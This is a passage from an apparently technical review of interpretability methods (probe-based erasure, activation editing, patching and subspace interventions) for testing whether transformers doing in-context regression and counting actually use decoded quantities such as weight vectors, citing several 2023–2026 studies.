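Another remedy, besides the penalty, could be to find the smallest edit when size is measured relative to how much the activations normally vary. If C is the covariance matrix of the activations, this edit is C P^T (P C P^T)^-1 (w' − ŵ). In the example with a2 and a3, it adds 1 to a2 and nothing to a3, even with the unpenalised probe. For a single target, it moves the activations along their covariance with the target, which is also the direction a ridge probe approaches as its penalty grows. Since very large penalties worked worse in both networks, this version needs testing too.

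### Erasing the decoded subspace

Erasure removes the decoded quantity instead of changing it. For a single direction u of length 1, the edit is

a' = a − α(u·a)u,

where α = 1 removes the component completely. For a weight vector, the researcher removes all directions that P reads and replaces them with their average over prompts. If the weights average zero and the network uses only the erased copy, it should then predict 0 for every query. This is a stricter test than checking whether predictions get worse, because almost any large disturbance makes them worse.

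Erasing the directions of one probe may leave the quantity almost fully decodable. In the example above, the unpenalised probe's direction lies mostly along a3, and erasing it leaves 99 percent of the weight in a2. A new probe could still recover the weight with an R² of 0.99. Researchers should therefore fit a new probe after the erasure before concluding that a model doesn't need the weights.

The result of an erasure test also depends on how much of the network runs after the erasure. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) removes the strongest direction of a probe and compares the result with removing random directions. It passes the edited activations only to the output layer, so it measures whether that layer depends on the direction but misses any effect through later attention layers. In an in-context learner, a weight vector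 stored at a label position can reach the prediction only through attention, so this test would always find no effect.

Erasure and editing can give different results. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that a model usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong in long reasoning. A linear probe distinguished these failures from others with 71.6 percent accuracy, against 66.7 percent for always guessing the larger class. Liu tried to correct the failures by adding fixed directions to the activations in 29 ways, none of which had a clear effect. Erasing the decoded information lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while ten random erasures raised it by 0.3 points on average.

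Liu concludes that the failure signal shares directions with information required to answer the question. This fits the results, although steering with such a weak probe was unlikely to work well anyway. In regression, too, a loss of accuracy after erasing the probed directions would show that the network depends on something in them, but not necessarily on w.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, therefore measured removal and recovery separately. They gave Pythia-410M, a language model, prompts with different counts of two symbols and measured how the counts changed its preference between two answers. They then set the outputs of selected attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) to zero or replaced them with average outputs from prompts with the other counts.

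When one symbol came entirely before the other, zeroing a single head removed 91 percent of the effect in one order, and replacing that head's output closely reproduced the effect, scoring 0.97 out of 1. In the reverse order, zeroing twelve heads removed only 66 percent, and replacing their outputs scored 0.76. Zeroing random heads from the same layers removed 2 to 7 percent across the orderings tested. Li and colleagues point out that losing the effect after removal may only reflect disruption, while replacement can change the answer even if other heads would have preserved the effect after removal.

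### Counts and beliefs in language models

The count of ones in a sequence of coin flips is a close analogue of X^T y. It is a running sum that, together with the sequence length, contains all the information a predictor needs from the data. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) gave language models sequences of 0s and 1s. Ridge probes jointly recovered the count and the length with an R² of 0.9998 in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

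Part of this score probably comes from sequence length alone, since longer sequences tend to contain more ones. Probes for the proportion of ones, which is closer to the quantity the prediction depends on, reached only 0.904 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.779 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Chlon and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on pairs of prompts with different counts and copied all or part of the activation from one run into the other. They measured how much this restored the difference between the scores of the two possible answers, with 1 meaning full restoration. At layer 24, copying a learned low-dimensional subspace gave 0.880, almost as much as copying the whole activation (0.887). Copying random subspaces gave −0.047.

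This is good evidence that the model's prediction depends on a few directions at that layer, but weaker evidence that these directions encode the count. Chlon and colleagues learned the subspace for patching and did not edit the activation through the count probe, which had reached 0.9998. The copied directions could therefore encode the proportion of ones or the prediction itself. Editing the activation through the count probe could help distinguish these possibilities, because adding one to the count should change the prediction much more after 4 flips than after 256.

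Dai and colleagues used their interventions to compare algorithms. They gave Qwen-3-1.7B sequences from hidden Markov models and calculated the beliefs each candidate algorithm would compute at every step. One candidate predicts from the last symbol alone, and another, the n-gram predictor, applies weights learned from the prompt to the last few symbols. They fitted probes for these beliefs on the activations' main principal components, then edited the activations towards the beliefs for a different sequence.

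A probe could accurately decode the belief based on the last symbol in both settings, so its score alone would not have shown that editing this belief had different effects in each. When the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, editing it had essentially no effect, while editing the n-gram belief did have an effect. When the last symbol almost identified the hidden state, both edits worked.

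Dai and colleagues conclude that the model uses something like an n-gram predictor with weights learned by gradient descent. But the n-gram belief they edited is the predictor's output, which corresponds to w·x_query in regression. Changing an internal copy of the prediction would change the model's output whichever algorithm had computed the prediction. The n-gram predictor's weight matrix is the closest counterpart to a regression weight vector. They probed for this matrix, but their main intervention results are for the beliefs.

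In some cases, a probe scored well but even replacing the whole activation failed. This happened in the first three layers of Qwen-3-1.7B in the slowly changing setting, and in OLMo-2-1B. In the early layers, this is probably because the intervention replaced the activation at only one position, so later layers could still collect the original sequence from the others.

### Pasting new problems into the upper layers

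Guo and colleagues tested a larger part of a network in 2023. Their probes had suggested that the lower layers transform the inputs and the upper layers do the regression. To check the claim about the upper layers, they cut a trained 12-layer transformer at layer 4, where the transformed inputs were easiest to decode, and gave ordinary 20-dimensional linear regression problems directly to the upper layers.

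The upper layers take activations in the format that the lower layers produce, so Guo and colleagues trained a small embedding layer to supply that format. With a one-layer transformer as the embedding, the upper layers predicted almost as well as the optimal ridge predictor. A linear map of each position gave reasonable but worse predictions, which improved slightly when the map also copied each input to its label's position.

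The embedding could not have solved the problem alone, because with this prompt format a one-layer transformer does no better than a trivial predictor. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the upper layers can do most of the regression. Pasting in untrained upper layers under the same conditions would be a useful further control, since the embedding might learn to use even random layers to some extent.

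Pasting can't show whether the upper layers form a weight vector, since a network that mixes labels by similarity would pass the same test. But it helps us choose where to edit. If the regression starts after layer 4, any weight vector the network uses should appear above that layer, and edits below that layer should have little effect.

### Edits that work through an unused pathway

A successful edit can also be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that editing a subspace can make a model behave as if a feature had changed by activating a "dormant parallel pathway", which the model doesn't normally use for that feature.

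For example, suppose the network gets the second weight from another position. At the position we edit, the number c also equals the second weight, but later layers ignore it. The number q is always 0 there, but later layers would add it to the second weight if it were not. We then replace the component along the direction (1, 1)/√2 in (c, q) with the one from a prompt whose second weight is 0 instead of −1. This adds 0.5 to both c and q, so the prediction for the input (1, 1) rises from 1 to 1.5. The edit looks half successful, since a second weight of 0 would give 2, even though neither c nor q normally carries the second weight to the output.

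Replacing both numbers has no effect, because q is 0 in both prompts. Replacing only the component along (1, −1)/√2 would lower the prediction by 0.5, which cancels the rise. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of replacing perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of replacing all of it. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction.

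Makelov and colleagues conclude that researchers need further evidence that the model uses the edited subspace, not that subspace edits are useless. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, a 2024 reply by Wu and colleagues disputes the dormant-pathway interpretation. Tanyel and Ayvaz's own explanation, which doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute, is that many methods learn a subspace by rewarding larger effects, so they tend to find parts whose effects exceed that of the whole.

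In one case they cite, a learned direction for sentiment scored 109.8 percent on a measure where replacing the whole activation scored 100 percent. In their own experiments just before the output, DAS trained with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a larger effect, had a far larger effect than replacing the whole activation. Training it to match the effect of changing the input removed most of the excess across fourteen models. The subspace of Chlon and colleagues passes this check because its effect stayed just below that of replacing the whole activation.

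An edit through a regression probe is less prone to this problem because the researcher fits the probe to decode w, not to change the output. Choosing the penalty by intervention error does use the output, but the target is w'·x_query, so overshooting counts as an error. The researcher should still choose the penalty on one set of prompts and test the edits on another.

Edits can still produce unusual activation values, especially with unpenalised probes. In the example with a2 and a3, the smallest edit moves a3 by ten standard deviations. If later layers respond to a3 at such values, the edit might change the prediction to 2 through a pathway that ordinary prompts never activate. Comparing the edited activations with those from prompts whose true weights are w' would reveal such unusual values.
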